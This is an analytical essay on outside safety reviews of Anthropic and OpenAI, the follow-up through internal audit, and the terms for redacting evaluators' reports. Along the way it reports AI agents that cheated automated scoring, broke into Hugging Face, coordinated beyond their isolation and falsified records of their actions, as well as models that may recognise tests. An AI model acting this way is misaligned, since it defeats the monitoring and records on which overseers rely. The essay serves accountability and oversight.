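The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, was faster. Anthropic shared its draft report with METR on 11 February 2026. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review by 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions (actions against its developers' intentions) was "very low but not negligible".

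METR had two large reservations. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which made the results less reassuring. The model had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment missed. METR saw it cheat in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

The other reservation was about how Anthropic decided that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR pointed out that five of the 16 had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Three had at first said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible.

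The staff who changed their answers may have misunderstood the question at first, or they may have noticed which answer the company preferred. METR couldn't tell which, because Anthropic had not described the follow-up in enough detail. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in a separate document about the model, but someone who read only the risk report would not have known that nearly a third of the staff surveyed had once disagreed with it. An outside reviewer can support insiders by making sure such disagreements stay visible.

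Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's concerns and created others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that an experiment on covert sabotage had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

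After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues, all concerning the report's reasoning or information. For example, Anthropic had traced the danger of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, while METR thought other stages of training could also produce them. Fixing such a gap improves the company's argument and may help its staff think more clearly, but METR did not report that Anthropic had changed the model or held anything back.

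METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore rested on evidence that was not available until after the model's release. A company that wants a review to inform its release decision has to ask for one earlier and expect a less confident answer.

METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended that readers refer to its review of the February draft. This is sensible because that draft shows how well the company reasoned before free expert advice improved the argument in the March version.

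### May and October 2026: right conclusion, weak argument

METR's next review was less favourable. In its broader February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

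METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the section, and in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still found the support inadequate.

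A company could easily and truthfully summarise this review as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", but that would leave out the more useful half, METR's criticism of the company's argument. A developer that reaches the right conclusion by a poor argument may reuse that argument for its next model, when the conclusion is wrong. Readers of an outside review should therefore check whether the evaluator accepted the company's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

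In October METR staff reviewed a different section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for evaluators. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

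That agreement deserves less weight than the one in March, when METR could question Anthropic at length. A reviewer who sees only the company's own account can find gaps in the logic but can't discover, as METR did in 2025, that an answer about training was wrong. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found in November that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

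### Two cases where OpenAI made changes

The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments gave outsiders a chance to influence the evidence before a release. The experiments tested whether a version of the model that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous would reach a level of biological or cyber ability that the company classes as High. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to the model card published with gpt-oss in August 2025, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten. Among other changes, it added training data and replaced an outdated virology test with the latest version.

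These totals combine all three reviewers, so they do not show how often OpenAI followed METR's advice compared with the others'. OpenAI also did the counting, and some of the changes were clarifications to the text. But OpenAI says the feedback also changed its final method for training the dangerous version of the model, which was part of the safety work itself. This plausibly made OpenAI's estimate of the danger more reliable, but OpenAI still released the model, and nothing suggests that the review made it reconsider the release.

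The US government's testing body, CAISI, got a quicker response. In 2025 it found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken over the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, and its attack worked about half the time, even though OpenAI's existing protections had seemed to make the vulnerabilities harmless. That September, OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

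This is the clearest case of an outsider making a product safer, but it was also an easy one. CAISI could demonstrate the problem, the repair evidently took little work, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop attackers from taking over its customers' accounts. METR's objection that a model might recognise tests has none of these advantages. Nobody can demonstrate it quickly, and taking it seriously might require months of research. A company's quick response to a security bug is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a warning that takes much more work to address.

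### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under a contract with METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

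*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits the investigators made to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned only the first, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and to run more experiments. After they pointed out in their second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

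The extra visits improved the report. The investigators had first thought that a term used throughout the agents' messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If they had published after two days, they might have misdescribed who was coordinating whom.

By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Spending just an hour on each transcript would have taken 1,300 hours. Three people working ten hours a day had about 180 hours on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading.

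Much of that work went to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. A more ordinary problem, Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, was that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

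Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the AI analysts would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change. Future investigators could have models from several developers read the same transcripts, then check by hand the places where the models disagree. METR had already recommended in March that Anthropic use more than one model, with some human checking, for its most important reviews.

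Wijk and colleagues reached four main findings:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They cooperated on large projects to cheat its automated scoring, and some took risks with their own results to get information for the group.
- The attack seemed to come mainly from a wish to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.
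- The agents researched how to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

Given the finding about falsified records, any evaluator who relies on transcripts may be reading ones that an AI agent has altered, even with unrestricted access to the company's logs.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It excluded incidents during earlier training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another incident. The Indian Express notes that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised. OpenAI's own report covers those two months, but in less depth, and the METR and Redwood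 team did not see it before publication.

A month earlier, METR had published what it thought a proper investigation should include. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to establish both what the agents did and how training and working conditions had produced their motives. That would require access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. The August team documented the agents' actions unusually well for six days' work, but its remit was too narrow for it to explain why OpenAI's training had produced such agents or to judge whether the company's remedies would work.

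Wijk and colleagues also admitted that METR's need to stay on good terms with developers affected their work. They knew the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and wrote that this concern influenced some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

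It is hard to say what OpenAI did differently because of the outside assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, but does not credit it with a particular decision. OpenAI tightened security and slowed some research after the incident, but it had strong reasons to do so anyway, and it published its plan on the same day as the outside report. The documented effect is that the investigators' objections got them more complete data, which gave the public a better account of what happened.

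### Documented and plausible effects

Preparing material for an external evaluator can help a company find problems it had overlooked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

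Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Before METR had criticised anything, staff who had to hand over a complete set of records discovered that their set was incomplete. This probably happens often, because people check their work more carefully when they know somebody else will look at it, but companies have little reason to publicise it. METR also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and found new weaknesses for both companies to fix.

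The table separates the changes that the published accounts support from further effects that are plausible but unproven.

| Review | Documented change | Plausible further effect | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure | Later models came under less of this pressure | Training records for those models |
| METR, March 2026 | Anthropic revised its argument, and METR withdrew eight objections | Anthropic took models' ability to recognise tests more seriously | New experiments that staff can trace to METR's advice |
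| METR, May 2026 | Anthropic planned changes to the section, though METR still found it inadequate | Anthropic relied less on staff surveys afterwards | The evidence it used for its next models |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | Its estimate of the danger became more accurate | Results from before and after the changes |
| CAISI, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities | Its engineers looked for similar flaws in other products | Later security tests |
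| Hugging Face, August 2026 | OpenAI supplied fuller data and used the findings in its own analysis | It chose stronger safeguards than it would have otherwise | Drafts of its plan from before and after the visits |

None of these accounts shows a review delaying or stopping a release. That could be because the risks were low, as the evaluators believed for most of these models, or because METR usually reviewed Anthropic's argument after the model was in use. An evaluator who wants to affect a release needs the company to agree in advance that a critical objection will at least postpone the release until the board has read the review.

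There is also very little public evidence that the reviews strengthened the internal safety teams, though they plausibly did. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal team's criticisms, so the company's authors knew that an outsider could see which ones they had ignored. Finding out whether this helped would require asking the internal reviewers whether they won arguments in 2026 that they would have lost in 2024.

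### Following up through internal audit

METR's March review ended with nine recommendations for better evidence and lower risk. METR could publish them, but it could not make Anthropic carry them out or report back. METR also said its pilot with four developers "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

An internal audit function could do the follow-up. Its staff already report to the board, and they will still be at the company when the evaluators have left. The professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors require them to confirm that managers have carried out agreed actions, and to tell the board if managers accept a risk that seems too great. Applied to outside safety reviews, this could work as follows:

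1. The auditors record every recommendation in the evaluator's own words, along with how serious the evaluator thinks it is.
2. A named manager accepts or refuses each one in writing, gives a reason, and sets a date for any action.
3. When the date arrives, the auditors check the evidence themselves instead of asking the manager whether the work is finished.
4. The board's safety or audit committee receives a list of serious recommendations that managers have refused or failed to carry out on time. It either orders them to act or records that it accepts the risk.
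5. The next evaluator gets the full list before starting work.

The difficult step is deciding when the company has finished acting on a recommendation. The table uses four recommendations METR made to Anthropic in March. The two right-hand columns contain this report's suggestions, not a record of what Anthropic did.

| METR's recommendation | An answer that should not be enough | Better evidence |
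|---|---|---|
| Monitor close to 100 per cent of Claude Code use inside the company, instead of 10 per cent | An approved plan to expand monitoring | Logs from a randomly chosen week that show the share monitored |
| Rule out dangerous abilities with something stricter than a survey of 16 employees | A survey of 50 employees | Tests for which staff wrote down in advance what result would be alarming |
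| Use several AI models, ideally with human checks, for important reviews | A new written policy | Records of recent reviews, including cases where the models disagreed |
| Keep some alignment tests aside that nobody uses to improve the models | A list of such tests | Access records that show training staff have not used them |

Without this kind of follow-up, a company can answer a recommendation by rewording its claims. If METR says that a claim about monitoring is too confident, the safety team can write a more modest claim and leave the monitoring unchanged. METR then drops the objection from its next draft, even though the agents are as free to misbehave as before. An auditor who asks for the logs would notice that the monitoring had not changed.

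Old problems can also return. METR warned in October 2025 that models might recognise Anthropic's tests, and its main disagreement in March was a similar objection. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The problem is difficult, and Anthropic may have worked hard on it in between. But a board that saw three separate documents could easily miss that the same doubt had lasted ten months. With a running list, it could ask what staff had tried and whether they needed more time or money.

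A safety argument can also lose a condition it depends on without anyone deciding to remove it. METR noted in March that the 2025 report had depended on the explicit condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker protections. The new report did not include that condition, and METR's objection remained after Anthropic's revisions. An auditor comparing the two reports would ask whether the condition was still true and who had decided to leave it out.

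Internal audit could be especially useful after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI kept its remedies outside the investigators' scope. Auditors could test whether each promised safeguard was working and report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. An external evaluator could later repeat a sample of those tests. This would also help safety staff, because the auditors would routinely report missed deadlines to the board, and a researcher who thought a repair was overdue would not have to accuse her manager.

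The system has weaknesses. Few internal auditors know enough about AI to judge whether a test for deception is any good, so they would need help from evaluators or from safety staff who did not do the original work. A board can read the list and do nothing. Managers may also start refusing ambitious recommendations so that they don't miss deadlines.

Simple totals can mislead the board too. A company that fixed all 17 minor issues in METR's early 2025 draft and ignored all six significant ones could report that it had resolved 74 per cent of the issues. The auditors should leave out the percentage and list the unresolved significant issues first, with the names of the managers responsible.

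## Deciding what the public may read

A board can ignore an evaluator's objections with few consequences if nobody outside the company knows about them. A confidential review still helps the safety team a little, because the team can tell executives that METR or Apollo Research agrees with it. But executives who have already rejected the team's argument can still reject it when METR agrees. If the review is published, they also have to explain their decision to journalists, customers and investors.

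In the earlier model, a company fixes a problem when the repair costs less than p × L, its expected loss from exposure. Suppose the repair costs 10, exposure would cost 40, and a confidential review has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The expected loss is only 4, so the company leaves the problem alone. If the evaluator can publish, exposure is certain and the expected loss is 40. If the company removes the evidence from the published version and readers' doubts halve the damage, the expected loss of 20 is still enough to make it act. But if the company removes the finding itself, the expected loss falls back to 4. An evaluator should therefore defend its right to state findings above all, even if it gives way on some of the evidence.

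Giving way has drawbacks, though. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. AI companies rarely share technical details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work. Scientists outside the industry could suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than insiders from faster progress, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. Readers who can see an evaluator's evidence and methods can also tell whether it is competent or just friendly to the company.

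### When companies have a good reason for secrecy

Secrecy about an unrepaired security weakness is easy to accept. If METR finds a way for agents to avoid a company's monitoring software, publishing the method immediately could help someone use it. This reason no longer applies once the company repairs the weakness. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, so the wait can be short. If a repair takes a year, the public should learn well before then that something is wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't explain how to exploit the weakness.

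A set of questions that gets a model to help make a virus more infectious may work on other models for years, so publishing it is dangerous. But an evaluator can leave out the questions and still report that the model gave dangerous help, how often it did, and whether the company's safeguards stopped it.

Trade secrets cause more trouble. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be valuable to a rival and may also explain why the model learned to hide its mistakes. The company has a fair claim to keep the details of its training method secret, but a much weaker claim to hide that the method made the model less honest.

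Companies reasonably fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, but control over evaluators' reports does little to prevent this, since an evaluator can tell a rival a secret without publishing it. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor address the danger more directly.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed.

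Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI also disputed the account, saying it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

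These replies contradict Reuters' sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI denied control over the full text but not over particular passages. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can block almost any finding without a formal right to approve the report. Still, Reuters did not name its sources, and they may have had an interest in the outcome.

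A company can also influence a report without invoking a contract clause. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know "explicitly or implicitly" that their privileged access involves a trade-off. When METR and Redwood Research wrote about the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. Comments can correct mistakes, and a careful evaluator should want them. But a change of emphasis can make a serious problem look minor, and a note about redactions won't tell readers about that change.

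It is hard to say why Anthropic became more flexible. More than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' public letter, which called for independent control of findings, and Amodei had publicly promised something similar. The Reuters story did not cause the change it described, because it appeared afterwards, in the week of 12 October. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

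### The rules the evaluators accepted

Those terms let METR, which is in the top tier, publish without approval, while SecureBio, which is in the first tier, still needs it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides define beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. According to Reuters, evaluators in the second tier have similar rights.

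Anthropic can reasonably be cautious at first with organisations it does not know. But a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for its current report and also hopes Anthropic will move it to a higher tier. A critical report might delay both. The two sides could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance on what the evaluator must do to move up, such as completing one review without a security breach.

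OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. The table compares these arrangements with two other METR projects, whose terms greatly affected what the public could read.

| Arrangement | What the company may keep out of the report | What the evaluator may tell readers about this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | The whole report, by refusing approval | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | Information in narrow, predefined categories | That it disagrees with a redaction |
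| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; statements by employees that OpenAI has not confirmed and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
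| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | That it considers a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on them |

The rule about internal-only models could seriously distort what readers learn from Transluce. Its staff will have access to at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. If OpenAI's tests catch deception well in the released models but badly in the internal one, the public report would describe only the successes, even though embedded evaluators are there partly to find dangers that arise before release.

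Transluce has some protection against this. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee could act on a bad result about the internal model, but if it did nothing, Transluce still could not publish the result.

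Apollo has what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to its statement in thezvi, each of its two reports will include the questions it could not assess, so readers will at least know where Apollo offers no reassurance.

### When employees say something the company has not confirmed

Evaluators learn a lot from casual conversation with employees, but an employee may be wrong, exaggerate or only half remember something. OpenAI therefore lets Apollo publish information from employee discussions only if Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.

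Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can ask for that weekend's logs, and if the gap appears in them, it doesn't need to rely on the engineer's word. If it can't get the logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what happened. OpenAI may confirm it, say the engineer misunderstood, or decline to answer. If it declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

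An attestation can make evidence stronger, because a company can disown an engineer's remark more easily than its own formal statement. It also gives OpenAI time to catch an error in the remark before Apollo publishes it. But the rule works badly for information that only employees have, such as a manager's spoken instruction to stop a test. OpenAI can refuse to confirm the instruction, and the public will learn only that it refused to confirm something.

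Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked. If only three people knew that the monitoring system was off, OpenAI can easily guess which of them told Apollo. Apollo could batch its requests, mixing statements from employees with facts it has already found in documents, so that OpenAI can't assume an employee prompted each one. It could also wait several weeks before asking, unless the danger is urgent. Neither precaution helps much when the employee is the only person who could have known.

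### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year for the Frontier Risk Report. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

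This arrangement let a company stop METR from revealing facts, such as how much of its agents' work the company monitored, but not from concluding that the agents were dangerous. Some of METR's previous agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. This time, METR published the unwelcome conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not to make them hard to shut down.

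Each company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. None of the four did, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left after seeing METR's private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with developers led it to offer the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably deprived the public of useful information, because a customer or regulator who wants to put pressure on the worst company has to know which one it is. METR stood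 by its conclusions despite this restraint.

### METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any increase came from using AI to do AI research, and what might slow progress. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

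METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, a little over 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

The six-person embedded team that Anthropic announced in October did not do this assessment, although the dates overlap. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project began well before the company promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise. The difference matters for publication because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in a few agreed categories.

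Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and records of how efficient its training had become. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic refused to share some information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR needed their expertise, but relying on them gave the company some influence over how METR understood the data.

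METR reached these main conclusions:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.
- Most of the acceleration probably came from AI, perhaps about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, a pace of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI's contribution.
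- Faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- AI mainly assisted human researchers, but there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.
- METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

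The estimate of a doubling rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, Bot Mutiny reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an employee who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

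According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. Somebody with access only to the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included the detailed description of METR's data and the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

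METR acknowledged that readers could not assess the evidence themselves and had to rely on its judgement far more than it would have liked. Cotra, who works at METR, had warned against this six weeks earlier. For example, METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, so an economist or chip engineer might have found something it missed if they had been able to see the analysis.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case behind the redactions. This may be right, but METR more cautiously said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers who assume that the redacted pages are worse than the published ones could be badly wrong.

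McCandlish responded on the day of publication. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the arguments.

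The roadmap argument is a good one for specific techniques. If Anthropic has found a much cheaper way to train models, publishing the full details could speed up the whole industry. But redacting them would also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed if safety had been its only reason.

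### How a redacted report can mislead

On 5 November, METR also published its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The review came out of the same 11 weeks of work as the assessment, which measured how fast Anthropic's progress had become. It judged whether Anthropic had described that pace accurately and argued well about the risk. METR could compare the public version of the risk report with the private one.

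Anthropic told readers of the public version that AI had considerably sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text expressed more doubt. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private text to calculate the acceleration from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

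Anthropic's public sentence may have been strictly true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. This is a strong reason to let evaluators read a company's risk report before redaction, and to have them say whether the public version leaves readers with the same impression.

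The difference could also affect what Anthropic has to do. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic may have been planning this anyway. But METR had raised the question publicly, even though most of the evidence was missing, so Anthropic could no longer settle it privately without people noticing.

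Companies can withhold evidence without redacting anything, so an evaluator that checks only redactions will miss evidence that was never included. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers said they had not judged whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

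### Contract terms that limit abuse

A developer and an evaluator should agree on a closed list of grounds for redaction before the work begins. The list could cover instructions that would help someone cause serious harm, unrepaired security weaknesses, technical details that a rival could copy, and private information about customers or employees. The developer would have to name the ground for each passage it wanted to remove, and everything else would stay. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad for the list, because almost any bad safety finding could hurt sales.

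A short list of what a developer may remove can still include a very broad category. Anthropic's October terms promise narrow categories, but the company has described information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. Much of METR's evidence in November concerned compute and training, so if these become a category, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence under the new terms. The list should therefore protect the developer's methods but let the evaluator publish their effects. For instance, METR could report that training had become cheaper without explaining how, perhaps giving a range instead of an exact figure.

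Deadlines stop a company from burying a report by taking a long time to read it. Timing would have mattered in November, because METR's findings were more useful to investors before Anthropic's planned share sale than after it. A workable schedule might be:

1. The company has ten working days to correct errors and request redactions.
2. The two sides have another five to settle disagreements, with an agreed person to decide any that remain.
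3. The evaluator publishes on the next day, whether or not the company has replied.
4. If the report describes an unrepaired security weakness, the evaluator holds back only that passage, until the company repairs it or 90 days pass.
5. After a year, the company must restore every redacted passage whose reason no longer applies.

Ten days should be enough for redactions. METR published its November assessment, redacted, seven days after the work ended. Releasing the withheld evidence later would be especially useful in AI, where a training method that is secret in 2026 may be common knowledge in 2027. Outsiders could also check old judgements against what happened next, even if the company had good reasons to withhold the evidence at first.

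The evaluator also needs the right to publish a note about what readers can't see. The note should be more specific than "Some information has been removed". In it, the evaluator should state what kind of evidence is missing, which conclusions depend on it, and whether the evaluator agrees with its removal. The evaluator should also say whether the missing evidence made it more or less worried, unless that would reveal a secret. METR's table in November included some of this information. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant, so readers had to trust its judgement about which ones mattered.

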